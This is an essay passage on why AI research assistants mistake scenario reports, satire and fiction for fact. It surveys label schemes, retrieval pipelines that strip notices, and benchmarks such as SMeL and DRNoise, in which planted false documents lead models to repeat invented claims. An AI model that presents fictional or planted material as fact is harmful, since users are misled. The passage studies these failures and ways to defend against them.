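In FactBank, published in 2009, the linguists Roser Saurí and James Pustejovsky labelled about 9,500 events in 208 news documents by how firmly the text presents each one as real. Each label gives the event's certainty as certain (CT), probable (PR), possible (PS) or underspecified (U), and its polarity as positive (+), negative (−) or unknown (u). CT+ means that a source presents the event as certainly having happened, CT− that it presents the event as certainly not having happened, and Uu that it makes no commitment either way.

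Every label belongs to a source, which is the author by default but may also be somebody the author quotes. Here are the labels for two earlier sentences from the invented port report and for a third invented sentence that quotes somebody inside the scenario.

| Sentence | Event | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In 2024 the port handled 2.1 million containers." | handled | Author | CT+ |
| "On 4 June 2031 the port lost power for nine days." | lost | Author | CT+ |
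| "The harbour master said the generators had probably failed." | failed | Harbour master, as quoted by the author | PR+ |
| Same sentence | failed | Author | Uu |

The real container traffic and the hypothetical blackout get the same label. Both labels are correct under the method, which records what a text commits its source to, because the sentence about the blackout contains no hedge. But a program that learned to predict these labels from single sentences would probably rate the blackout as certain.

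The harbour master's sentence suggests a remedy. An annotator could treat the scenario as a separate source and label the blackout CT+ for the scenario and Uu for the author. The existing notation would then distinguish "In S, p" from "p", but only if the annotator had read the foreword.

### Labels that software can read

A web page can also declare its document type in code that readers don't normally see. Many sites do this with schema.org, a shared vocabulary that search engines can read. In 2012, Brickley noticed that the false political story had the type "Article" and suggested adding a type for satire. He doubted that it would catch on, because publishers had little reason to want a label that would slow the spread of their outrageous stories.

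Schema.org now has a type for satire. *Schema.org 3.3* (2017) announced finer categories of news, and *Markup for News*, the project's guide to them, lists SatiricalArticle alongside types for opinion, analysis and background. The guide describes all of these as "pending", meaning they await wider review. There seems to be no equivalent for scenarios. In *Schema.org Version 30.0* (2026), the types directly under CreativeWork, the general category for documents and artworks, include ShortStory, Game and Thesis but nothing for a wargame report or a futures study. There is an ExercisePlan type, but it is for fitness training. A publisher could write "scenario exercise" in the general "genre" property, but software that looks only for standard types would miss it.

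Schema.org also has a label, *SatireOrParodyContent*, for people who review images and videos. Whether it applies depends partly on how someone shared the item. If a person reposts a satirical video without its context, the reviewer is more likely to rate it "missing context". A similar rule would suit scenarios shared without their preface.

AI developers use another set of labels to sort training data. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) divides web pages into 24 formats, including news articles, academic writing, tutorials and user reviews, but has none for scenarios. "Creative Writing" covers stories, novels, poems and songs, while a "Knowledge Article" has a neutral style and comes from a moderated platform or a reputable source. A government wargame report fits "Knowledge Article" better. When a page has several formats, the classifier chooses the most prominent, so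 a report that mixes real data with hypothetical events gets one label for both.

Grouping pages automatically doesn't solve the problem either. Wettig and colleagues converted pages into embeddings and used an algorithm to sort them into 24 clusters. The clusters scored about 0.46 against topic but only 0.13 against format, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match, so a report of a real blackout and a scenario about one would probably land in the same cluster.

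Labelling documents as scenarios or factual reports would probably be affordable. For *Essential-Web v1.0*, Essential AI (2025) used a model with only half a billion parameters to label every document in a collection of 24 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) by topic, format, complexity and quality. Developers could train a similar model to recognise scenarios, but someone would first have to define the category and label examples.

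### Results from satire detection

Among tasks with published scores, satire detection is the closest to recognising scenarios, and some of its tests use single sentences. For *SeLeRoSa*, Smădu, Iuga and colleagues (2025) collected 13,873 sentences from satirical and ordinary Romanian news sites and had at least three people label each one. The annotators agreed on 71.1% of labels, even after the researchers had discarded the sentences marked uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 labelled 65.2% of the test sentences correctly, slightly better than the 59.5% it would have scored by calling every sentence ordinary. The reasoning model o4-mini scored 72.5%, and the best model trained on the task scored 76.9%. The researchers had replaced the names of people, places and organisations with tags, so the models couldn't use an invented or famous name as a clue.

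Newer models did not do much better in a follow-up study, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested models on the original sentences and on versions that mixed Romanian with English, German, French or Italian. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on satirical and ordinary sentences and has a maximum of 100.

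| Model | Plain Romanian | Mixed-language sentences checked by people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71.3 | 59.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.1 | 58.1 |
| GPT-5 | not tested | 61.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 58.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | not tested | 59.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, trained on the task | 78.3 | 72.6 |

The mixed-language column is less reliable than it looks, because its 391 sentences are all variants of at most 50 originals. Mixing languages also makes the task harder for reasons unrelated to scenarios. The Romanian-only scores are the better comparison, and they suggest that a sentence without its article often doesn't contain enough information.

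Whole articles give classifiers more information, including clues to the publisher. The classifier in *Detecting Satire in the News with Machine Learning* (2018) missed 42 of 882 satirical articles and wrongly flagged 11 of 11,892 ordinary ones, but the paper suggests it may have learned to recognise the publishers. Smădu and colleagues cite a 2019 study by McHardy and colleagues in which satire detectors relied on superficial features of particular sources. In *Make Satire Boring Again*, Ozturk, Cekinel and Karagoz (2025) reduced the problem by using language models to remove stylistic bias from the training data, though this brought little benefit for the language model Llama-3.1. A scenario detector could similarly learn which institutes publish wargames and then flag their factual reports as well.

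High scores may also come from an easier task. The models in *WISE* (Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury, 2026) reached 87.6% accuracy on 20,000 Reddit titles, but they had to separate satire from fake news, neither of which is a factual report.

A model can know that an article is satire and still misinterpret it. Gupta and colleagues told their models that the articles were satirical, yet the four small open models often restated invented people and events as fact. When asked for a straightforward explanation of the Australian articles, those models averaged between 1.7 and 2.0 out of 5 for identifying the real target. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.1 and 4.5 on a smaller sample. Labelling each sentence as real or exaggerated beforehand lowered the target scores in 14 of 16 comparisons, apparently because the labels discouraged models from using real events mentioned in exaggerated sentences.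 Scenario reports pose the same difficulty, since one sentence may combine a real port with a hypothetical blackout.

False alarms would be a serious problem on the open web, where scenarios are probably rare. In tests by Smădu and colleagues, GPT-5 mini labelled between 26% and 30% of ordinary sentences satirical. If ten of 1,000 documents were scenarios, a detector that found all ten but had a 26% false-alarm rate would also flag about 257 factual reports, and anyone who trusted it would mistake those reports for scenarios.

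These results don't show whether scenarios are easier or harder to detect than satire. Single sentences from a scenario are probably harder to detect than satirical ones, because scenarios are seldom absurd, but complete documents may be easier, because many contain a notice, a list of players or a set of rules.

### A procedure for assigning status

A research assistant should look outside the sentence before interpreting its wording. The following order is a proposal based on how reliable the signs are, and no one appears to have published a test of it.

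1. **Find the original document.** Read its beginning and end, and any disclaimer or series page that goes with it. A notice there usually settles whether the document contains a scenario.
2. **Compare the dates.** Establish the publication date from an archive or the publisher's own listing. If the event is later, rule out a record.
3. **Look for the structure of an exercise.** Check for players, rules, injects and alternative futures, especially if there is no notice.
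4. **Classify the individual statement.** Go back to the last point where the author entered or left the scenario, and separate supposed events from what the players really did.
5. **Search for independent evidence.** A real nine-day blackout at a large port would leave news reports and notices to shipping companies. Articles that merely repeat the document don't count. If the date has passed and there is no trace of such a large event, it probably didn't happen, but the same silence means little for a small or secret one.
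6. **Otherwise, mark the status "undetermined".** Say what is missing, and keep the statement's figures out of calculations about the world.

"Undetermined" describes what the reader knows, since the author did offer the statement as either fact or scenario. It is better than defaulting to one or the other, which would produce status errors or reverse errors.

Suppose in 2032 a research assistant finds the sentence about the port blackout on a site that has copied the middle of the report without its foreword. The assistant cannot find the original, the copy is dated 2032, and its pages don't mention any players. If the assistant also finds no news of the blackout, it could write: "An unsigned web page says the port lost power for nine days in June 2031, but no other source confirms this, and the page may be an extract from a scenario."

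## How search and retrieval separate a passage from its label

An AI research assistant can retrieve an unlabelled extract even when the complete original is online. Retrieval software searches for text that answers a question, and a scenario label rarely does. No published study seems to have counted how often scenario labels are lost this way, but several have measured what the software deletes and which passages it finds.

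### Text extraction

Web pages contain menus, adverts and cookie notices as well as their main text, so search systems usually remove this extra material first. Firecrawl, a service that fetches web pages for AI systems, by default returns only the main content and leaves out headers, navigation menus and footers, including any scenario notice in a footer. Extraction programs often remove sidebars too. In *AICC*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) describe a program they built to prepare training data. It deletes header and sidebar elements before a small model sorts the remaining blocks into main text and boilerplate.

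The same program deletes scripts, where many websites put their schema.org labels, so it would also remove a page type such as SatiricalArticle. Keeping these labels may not help much. Volpini, Raad and colleagues (2026), who work for a vendor of such markup, found in *Structured Linked Data as a Memory Layer for Agent-Orchestrated Retrieval* that it raised the accuracy of answers by 0.17 points on a five-point scale (the averages in their results table imply 0.27). They asked about topics such as restaurants and outdoor gear, and didn't test whether a model noticed what type of page it was reading.

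A retrieval system may be more likely to remove a scenario notice that appears on every page of a site than one that appears only once. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes a system that removes blocks of text found word for word on more than a certain share of an institution's pages, such as half. This removes menus and cookie banners, but on a site devoted to scenarios it would also remove a repeated notice such as "This page describes a hypothetical event".

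Many exercise reports are PDFs, where the label may be a running header such as "EXERCISE" at the top of each page. Developers generally treat running headers as noise. For *olmOCR* (2025), human raters checked whether PDF-to-text programs had removed "useless header/footer content", and programs earn points on a benchmark called olmOCR-Bench for leaving it out. Several programs score about 94% on that part of the benchmark, according to *dots.ocr* (2025). The models in *LightOnOCR* (2026), trained to transcribe the whole page, score between 20% and 31%. A developer who chose by score would pick a program that deletes the label. *Extracting Structured Requirements from Unstructured Building Technical Specifications for Building Information Modeling* (2025) describes software that also discards cover pages, and the cover may be the only place the word "wargame" appears.

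The invented port report has its notice in the foreword, as ordinary text, so the notice would probably survive extraction.

### Cutting the report into passages

Only one of the port report's thirty 300-word passages contains the label. If the system returns five of those passages, chosen without regard to where the label is, the probability that one of them contains the label is 5/30, or about 17%. The system would have to return 15 passages, half the report, to raise that probability to 50%. In a search of the whole web, most of the five passages would come from other documents. If only two came from the port report, the probability would be 2/30, or about 7%.

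Cutting documents at section boundaries can still separate a passage from its label. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund, 2026) compared fixed-length passages with passages cut at section boundaries, using 200 Wikipedia articles and 1,585 research papers. Cutting at section boundaries improved search more than adding headings or generated context did. But the port report's label is in the foreword, which is its own section, so this method would put the label and the blackout in different passages.

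### Ranking

The label's chance of being retrieved is lower than 17% when someone asks about the outage. For the question "How long was the port without power?", passages about failed generators and dark cranes will score higher than the foreword, which thanks the sponsors and explains that six teams took part in an exercise. If five other passages match the question better, the label won't be retrieved. Adding the word "exercise" to the question would help, but a person who knows to add it already knows what the label would tell them. Publishers could improve the odds by summarising the blackout in the same paragraph as the label.

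A search system can also rank a scenario above every factual source. Soon after Google introduced AI-written search answers across the United States, its system answered "How many rocks should I eat?" with advice from a satirical article. Google's *AI Overviews* explains that hardly anyone had written seriously about the question, a gap it calls a "data void". A geology software company had republished the satire, and the system linked to the company's site, one of the only ones that addressed the question. A filter that recognised satire by its publisher would have missed this copy.

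A port that has never had a long blackout has a similar void. Its real documents may describe generators and maintenance schedules, but none reports how many days an attack left the port without power, because no attack has done that. The scenario gives a number of days, along with a date. Google responded to the rocks answer by limiting satire and humour in its AI answers, among other changes, but its list of changes doesn't mention scenarios.

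### Snippets and opened pages

A research assistant usually sees search results before it sees a page. When *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested search agents, each search returned up to ten links with short snippets, and the model chose which to open. Most earlier agents reasoned directly from snippets, according to *OpenResearcher* (2026), so a label outside the snippet could not have influenced their answers.

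Developers have good reasons to keep snippets short and close to the question. The agent in *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) sees a 25-token extract from each section, chosen to match the question, and removing these extracts lowered its accuracy by 2.9 to 6.8 points. *CORE* (2026) returns only the most relevant snippet from each passage. It was more accurate than two rival systems in every comparison and returned far fewer tokens per search than one of them. But those comparisons scored answers against a reference answer, and a snippet doesn't need its label to supply that answer.

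A model can open the page and still miss a label in the foreword. The page-opening tool in *LiveBrowseComp* returns a summary based on a goal the model provides. If the goal is to find how long the port lost power, the summary can be accurate and still leave out the foreword. The browsing tool in *DeepPlanner* (2025) starts with the first part of a document, where a foreword would be, but keeps only what is relevant to the query. The browser in *OpenResearcher* has a "find" command that can take a model straight to the word "blackout" in the middle of a report.

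*Question's Gambit* (2026) sets a stricter rule that an agent must treat only an opened document, never a high ranking, as evidence that it has found the answer. This protects against pages that only look relevant, but an agent that followed the rule and opened the port report at the right page would still find a nine-day blackout described there as fact.

### Copies that look like confirmation

Suppose four news sites write about the port exercise and leave out that the blackout was hypothetical. A search might then return one passage from the report and one from each article. The report passage has at most a 1 in 30 chance of containing the label, and the articles seem to confirm the blackout independently.

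*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measured how common copying is and how it affects language models. In a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample was only about 28% of the collection and left out many copies. The researchers then showed four models false claims about invented people, supported by one or more news reports, and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the percentage of false claims each model accepted.

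| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three identical copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% could be chance, but its 100% for different wordings is worrying, because journalists who cover an exercise usually rewrite the story. These are small or older models, and current ones may do better. The note about a shared source isn't a reliable fix. It had no significant effect on the two small models, and it made Gemini 2.5 Pro reject true claims about invented people as well as false ones. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a related failure in medicine, where models gave too much weight to several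 publications from one trial even when they could recognise the shared origin.

### Putting the label back

Developers can attach the label to every passage, fetch it when a search returns a passage, or give the model the whole document. The token counts below are for the port report and assume that 300 words equal 400 tokens and that the system returns five passages.

| Remedy | Extra tokens stored | Extra tokens in the model's input | Main weakness |
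|---|---|---|---|
| 25-token header on every passage | 750 | 125 | One wrong header affects the whole report |
| Generated context of 50–100 tokens per passage | 1,500–3,000 | 250–500 | The context may omit the label |
| Opening passage added to the results | 0 | about 400 | The label may be somewhere else |
| Whole report | 0 | about 10,000 | Expensive for long documents |

A header could read "From a report on a March 2026 exercise. The June 2031 cyberattack and blackout are hypothetical." Adding it to the five passages makes them about 6% longer, and the label then appears with every passage instead of one time in six at best. The word "hypothetical" applies only to the cyberattack and blackout, not to the report's real container figures.

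Headers can also improve search. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, added a 150-character document summary to each passage. When they searched 362 non-disclosure agreements without the summaries, over 95% of the passages returned came from the wrong agreement. Across four legal collections, the summaries roughly halved this error rate. The gain is probably smaller where documents are less alike. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* reports "very limited gains" from generic document summaries, and Kuehlkamp and colleagues found that adding titles and section headings to passages raised a search score by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

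Anthropic recommends a more specific kind of header in a method it calls contextual retrieval. A model reads the whole document and writes 50 to 100 tokens of context for each passage. In the company's tests, this reduced the share of relevant passages missing from the top 20 results from 5.7% to 3.7%. Adding the same context to a keyword index reduced it to 2.9%, and having another model reorder the results reduced it to 1.9%. But Kuehlkamp and colleagues found that when the passages and their headers had to fit into 512 tokens, generated context made the results worse than no context, because it left less room for the evidence.

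Contextual retrieval might not restore a scenario label. Anthropic prompts the model for context that will help a search engine find the passage. A model could reasonably write "This passage describes the first day of the June 2031 cyberattack on the port", which would make the blackout look better documented than before. Hou and Chen (2026), in *ConTra*, trained small models to write such prefixes, and their method might make models more likely to leave out the label. They rewarded prefixes that raised search scores, penalised any longer than 16 tokens, and chose training examples in which a specific detail worked better than a general description. The word "hypothetical" seldom helps anyone find a passage about a blackout. A developer could add an instruction to state whether the events are real, though no one seems to have published a test of this.

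The label also has to be in text that the model can read. Some systems add a document's context to each passage's embedding but leave the passage's text unchanged. Hou and Chen tested one that scored 0.82 on its initial search. The score fell to 0.73 after a second model reordered the results, because that model received only the bare passages. When the passages had readable prefixes, the score after reordering was 0.81. The model that writes the answer doesn't receive the embedding either.

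Long headers can also make neighbouring passages hard to tell apart. When Hou and Chen removed the penalty on length, the average prefix from their largest model grew from 18 to 239 tokens and the final search score fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The longer prefixes repeated the same background. A system can avoid this problem by leaving the label out of the embedding and attaching it to each passage after ranking.

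A wrong header may be worse than none. If someone mislabels a real accident report as an exercise, a model could mistake any passage from it for part of an exercise. In a check of 200 prefixes, Hou and Chen found factual errors in 4.5%, or 16% when they left fact-checking out of the training. Suppose a system's headers are wrong 4.5% of the time, and it retrieves five passages from one document. If the document has a single header, all five passages share the mistake in 4.5% of cases. If a model writes each passage's header separately and the errors are independent, at least one of the five is wrong in 21% of cases, but the others will usually contradict it.

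Search scores are a poor way to catch these mistakes. Kuehlkamp and colleagues gave passages headings from unrelated documents. They found that search worked about as well on Wikipedia as it did without headings, and only slightly worse on research papers. Two of the three models that Hou and Chen trained without fact-checking did better on the initial search. Copying the label from the document's own notice, with a link to the page it came from, is safer than having a model infer it.

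A system can avoid generated headers by fetching the opening of every document that supplies a passage. For the port report this adds about 400 tokens, and it works because the notice is in the foreword. It fails when the notice is at the end or on a separate page, or when somebody has copied the report without its foreword. If the browsing tool summarises pages, it also needs instructions to state the type of document. If the model is given the whole report, it also receives any notice at the end. Anthropic suggests putting an entire collection into the prompt if it is under 200,000 tokens, and the port report has about 12,000. Neither method recovers a label that text extraction has already removed.

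None of this stops unlabelled news stories from outnumbering the original. To prevent that, a system has to group documents that derive from the same source and count each group once. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues showed models only the earliest report from each group of copies. The share of copied false claims that the models accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of true claims they accepted fell by at most 4.2 points. Finding the groups is harder. Text matching linked 92% of lightly edited copies to their originals, but none of 600 articles that language models had reworded. Comparing names, numbers and quotations caught 81% to 91% of the reworded articles, but only 17% of the articles that journalists had written from a shared source. Most coverage of an exercise is written by journalists in this way, so a system would probably do better to follow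 the articles' links and references back to the report. It should then keep the report, even if another document is earlier, because the report contains the label.

How sources should be grouped also depends on the statement they are meant to support. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) counts reposts, paraphrases and stories based on one press release as a single source, but treats separate first-hand reporting of the same event as independent. Two reporters who attended the port exercise would therefore count as independent sources. That is correct for what the players decided, but their reports are not evidence that a blackout happened, because neither reporter saw one.

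## What models do with a source whose label they can see

Even when a model sees a scenario label, the label may not affect what it writes. In the satire tests by Gupta and colleagues, telling small models that an article was satire often wasn't enough. Other researchers have tested larger models and complete AI research assistants with sources that were fictional, anonymous or wrong.

### The SMeL Test

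The published test closest to a labelled scenario uses fan fiction. For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) invented 600 US government agencies, crimes and natural disasters and had GPT-4o write documents about them. The documents imitate seven kinds of source: Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, the story site fanfiction.net, and rambling conspiratorial texts of unknown origin. A web address above each document names its supposed source. In one fan fiction story, a mother remembers reading that a federal disability institute has a budget of $9.5 billion, while the encyclopaedia entry gives $11 billion. Since the agencies and events don't exist, a model can't have learned about them in training, so any detail it gives must come from the documents.

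The researchers gave models three tasks. In "ignoring dubious sources", the model gets a factual question, 15 irrelevant web pages and one unreliable document that contains an answer, and it should reply "I don't know". "Resolving contradictions" adds a reliable document with a slightly different answer, which the model should prefer. In "active filtering", the model writes a short summary from one reliable and one unreliable document that don't contradict each other, and it should leave out the fact found only in the unreliable one.

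The table shows how often models failed when the unreliable document was fan fiction and the reliable one imitated Britannica.

| Model | Fan fiction is the only source | Britannica disagrees | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 99.8% | 14.0% | 79.0% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 98.3% | 4.2% | 26.2% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
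| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

When a story was the only source, o3 and GPT-4o almost always repeated its figure, but when Britannica gave a different figure, o3 nearly always chose Britannica's. The reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, resolved contradictions much better than the others, but this advantage shrank or disappeared in the summaries, where nothing contradicted the story. The story's invented fact appeared in about half of o3's summaries.

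The middle column somewhat overstates how often models believed the story, because the researchers counted any answer but the correct one, including "I don't know", as a failure. They also ran this task on 413 pairs of real news articles, each with one article from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, after inserting conflicting details such as the colour of someone's shirt. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 24% of these pairs, answering "I don't know" on 22% and giving a wrong answer on only about 2%.

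The 99.8% figure also needs some care. Ahdritz and Kleiman say they explicitly told the models to ignore any source that isn't unambiguously trustworthy, but the prompt they print has a milder instruction to discard sources "that are less trustworthy", which is odd when only one document is relevant. They also told the models to write only the answer, so a model that took the question to be about the story couldn't reply "In a fan-fiction story, the budget is $9.5 billion", which would have been correct. Summaries leave room for such a phrase, so they are probably the better guide to status errors, although the grading rule would probably have penalised a properly attributed mention too.

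All of these models are now out of date, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on current ones, although the documents and code are public. Newer models may do better, but size alone didn't help in 2025, when Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters was no better than Llama 3.1 with 8 billion at resolving contradictions.

### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

Ahdritz and Kleiman report that every model they tested could correctly identify the better sources when asked separately, so ignorance of which sources to trust doesn't explain these failures. In practice, the models also largely agreed with one another, trusting Reddit more than the other unreliable sources and fan fiction slightly more than 4chan.

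In one reasoning trace, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified a source as fiction but still reported a detail from it as fact. The model had a Wikipedia-style article and a fan-fiction story about the same invented agency. While planning, it wrote that "Fanfiction is creative writing, not a factual source" and that it might use the story to illustrate activities such as grants if another document confirmed them. No other document mentioned grants, but the model's draft said that the agency "may also administer programs, such as grants". The final summary named a "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which existed only in the story.

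The word "may" remained to the end, but it doesn't label the source as fiction, which the model had already identified it to be. A reader would conclude only that the programme is uncertain.

The same model sometimes made the opposite mistake with the news articles. In one case, the two articles disagreed about whether Colin Powell's shirt was yellow or pink. Gemini explained that the Reuters article was more trustworthy but still answered that it didn't know. Both kinds of mistake show that a model can judge its sources correctly without using that judgement in its answer, so asking a model whether it recognises a wargame report won't show whether it will cite one correctly.

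### One false document among many

A research assistant has more chances to catch a mistake than a model answering a single question, because it can search again. Two studies from July 2026 tested whether assistants use those chances. The false documents in these studies were not labeled as false, so the assistants had to judge them by their publisher, their style and any other evidence they could find.

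For *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) took 100 research questions from an existing benchmark, wrote a false conclusion for each and checked by hand that it was false. Their software, MisKnow-Agent, then produced 5,933 documents supporting those conclusions. One set promotes an invented setting in the chemistry program Gaussian, with false claims that it makes simulations at least 17.3% more accurate and that 92% of research groups in the field already use it. The researchers added such documents to the search results of two open-source assistants, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three different models.

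Their main measure is the false-conclusion adoption rate, the percentage of finished reports that endorse the false conclusion as their own. Reports that only mention, quote or refute the conclusion don't count, so this measure is better suited to status errors than the one in the SMeL summaries. A single false document raised the average rate from 0% to 54.7%, which was most of the total increase. The rate peaked at 61.0% with three false documents and was 58.3% with five.

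The adoption rate is how often the assistant retrieves a false document multiplied by how often it then adopts the document's conclusion. WebThinker, running on the model Intern-S1-Pro, retrieved a false document in 72% of tasks and adopted its conclusion in 76.4% of those, for an adoption rate of 55%. DeerFlow, using the same model, had an adoption rate of 76%, mostly because it retrieved false documents more often.

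Timing mattered more than anything else the researchers varied. Assistants adopted the documents' conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents appeared in the first search, and in 85.5% when they appeared at the end of the last search, just before writing began. When they appeared early, later searches could still turn up something better. Their position within a list of results made almost no difference.

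The table shows how adoption changed with the publisher and the style. Each run used up to three false documents.

| False document | Six open-source set-ups, average | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Paper from a high-authority institution | 61.0% | 54% |
| Paper from a medium-authority institution | 57.7% | 46% |
| Paper from a low-authority institution | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog, high authority | 53.0% | 41% |
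| News article, high authority | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post, high authority | 37.5% | 28% |

The 8% for Gemini Deep Research is the best evidence in these studies that an assistant can act on a source's identity. The researchers changed only the apparent publisher, keeping the quality of the writing the same. But they couldn't alter Gemini's search results, so they supplied the documents as local files, and its rates may differ for pages it finds itself.

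These newer models also adopted conclusions from documents they could identify as misleading. Before the main test, five models with access to search checked every document, and Zhu and colleagues kept only those that all five classified as misleading. One of the five, Qwen3.5-397B, later ran inside both assistants. In tasks where it retrieved a false document, it adopted the document's conclusion 51% of the time in WebThinker and 62% in DeerFlow. The five models had checked each document as a separate task with its own searches, and an assistant writing a report doesn't necessarily do this for every page it reads.

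### A ready-made answer

*DRNoise* (2026) examines what happens when the truth takes work to establish and a false answer is easy to find. One of its 100 tasks asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document gives the answer directly. An assistant has to combine a vendor directory, certificate dates and arrival records to identify Brindle Components, and a separate set of records leads to the same result. The researchers ran every task twice. In this task's second run, they added a short trade review naming a different supplier, Orison Fabrication, and changed nothing else in the collection.

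| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Correct answers that changed to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The last column counts only tasks that the model solved without the false document, so it excludes questions that were too hard for it anyway. That leaves about 13 tasks for Qwen3-32B, so its small loss of accuracy isn't a sign of resistance. GPT-5.4's accuracy also fell in a different assistant, MiroFlow, from 70% to 22%. These results may not hold for the newer OpenAI and Google models that have since replaced GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

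In the run that the researchers analysed in detail, GPT-5.4 switched from the correct answer to the false one on 68 tasks, but it could solve at least 59 of them when given the evidence directly. With all the records and the false document in its input and no searching, it answered 91 of 100 tasks correctly, so at most nine of the 68 can be among its remaining failures.

With the false document in the collection, GPT-5.4 made an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. It found a complete set of records for only 16 tasks, compared with 45 before. *DRNoise* describes this with a formula for the probability of a false answer:

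P(false answer) = (1 − *r*) δ₀ + *r* δ₁

Here *r* is the probability that the assistant finds evidence against the claim before it stops searching. It gives the false answer with probability δ₀ if it finds no such evidence and δ₁ if it does. For example, an assistant might always repeat a claim it hasn't refuted (δ₀ = 1) and never repeat one it has refuted (δ₁ = 0). If refuting the claim takes five searches and the assistant has a 20% chance of stopping before each one, then *r* is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the assistant gives the false answer about 67% of the time. Raising its search limit wouldn't help, because it stops before reaching the limit.

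Stopping early is only part of the problem, because δ₁ isn't zero for real assistants. The researchers closely read three hand-picked search records from GPT-5.4. In two of them, the assistant gave the false answer after evidence refuting it had already appeared in the results. This sample is too small and selective to show how common the error is.

### Which defences helped

General advice to be careful had a modest effect. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to check its answer against the documents and keep searching, it got 28 of 100 tasks right instead of 12. Zhu and colleagues gave DeerFlow a longer instruction to treat everything it retrieved as unverified until a primary source or independent reliable sources supported it. Adoption fell from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model.

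Specific warnings worked much better. GPT-5.4 got 67 tasks right when its prompt included a warning that summaries might state an answer directly and an instruction to check such answers against individual records. It got 64 right when the prompt required it to cite at least two records. *DRNoise* doesn't present these prompts as general defences, because they describe the trap in advance. An equivalent warning for scenarios would be that some documents narrate hypothetical events in the past tense. A developer could reasonably include this in every research prompt, since scenarios are a known kind of document, but none of these studies tried it.

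Zhu and colleagues had a second agent verify DeerFlow's finished reports claim by claim, which reduced adoption to between 20% and 58%. Adding the cautious prompt gave a range of 15% to 62%. The 62% came from Intern-S1-Pro, which did slightly worse with both defences than with either alone. The second agent searched the same collection, including the false documents, so it could find them again and accept them as support. A checker looking for confirmation of the port blackout could likewise accept unlabelled news articles about the exercise.

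Making the truth easier to find also helped. When one document stated the correct answer directly, GPT-5.4 solved 63 tasks despite the false one.

### Bixonimania and Google's AI Overviews

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and blamed it on blue light from screens. They published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that haven't been peer reviewed. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she lists the clues they planted. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. At least one paper contains the sentence "This entire paper is made up". According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew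 It Was Fake*, by April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini was attributing it to too much blue light.

The dates make it doubtful that a model read a notice here and ignored it. The first blog post appeared in March 2024, but the first paper, a preprint, went online only on 26 April. Any answer from April therefore came at most a few days after that paper, and may have come before it. Copilot and Gemini could have relied on the blog posts alone, and the published accounts describe the jokes and notices only in the papers. Even a system that found a paper might have seen just a snippet, without the methods section or the acknowledgements.

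The dates also suggest that those early answers came from live search, because companies usually take months to train a model and release it. Osmanovic Thunström emphasizes training data more. She designed the experiment around Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that developers use for training, though she also mentions that chatbots now get information from the internet in real time. Later answers could have come from either. When she described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens. They could have learned of bixonimania in training or found it by searching for eyelid problems and blue light.

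People also removed the label. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that a paper in a peer-reviewed journal cited her team's work and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Until the journal retracted the paper in March 2026, a search could turn up an apparently respectable source with no jokes in it. Bixonimania is now of little use as a test because news coverage has put many pages online explaining that it is fake.

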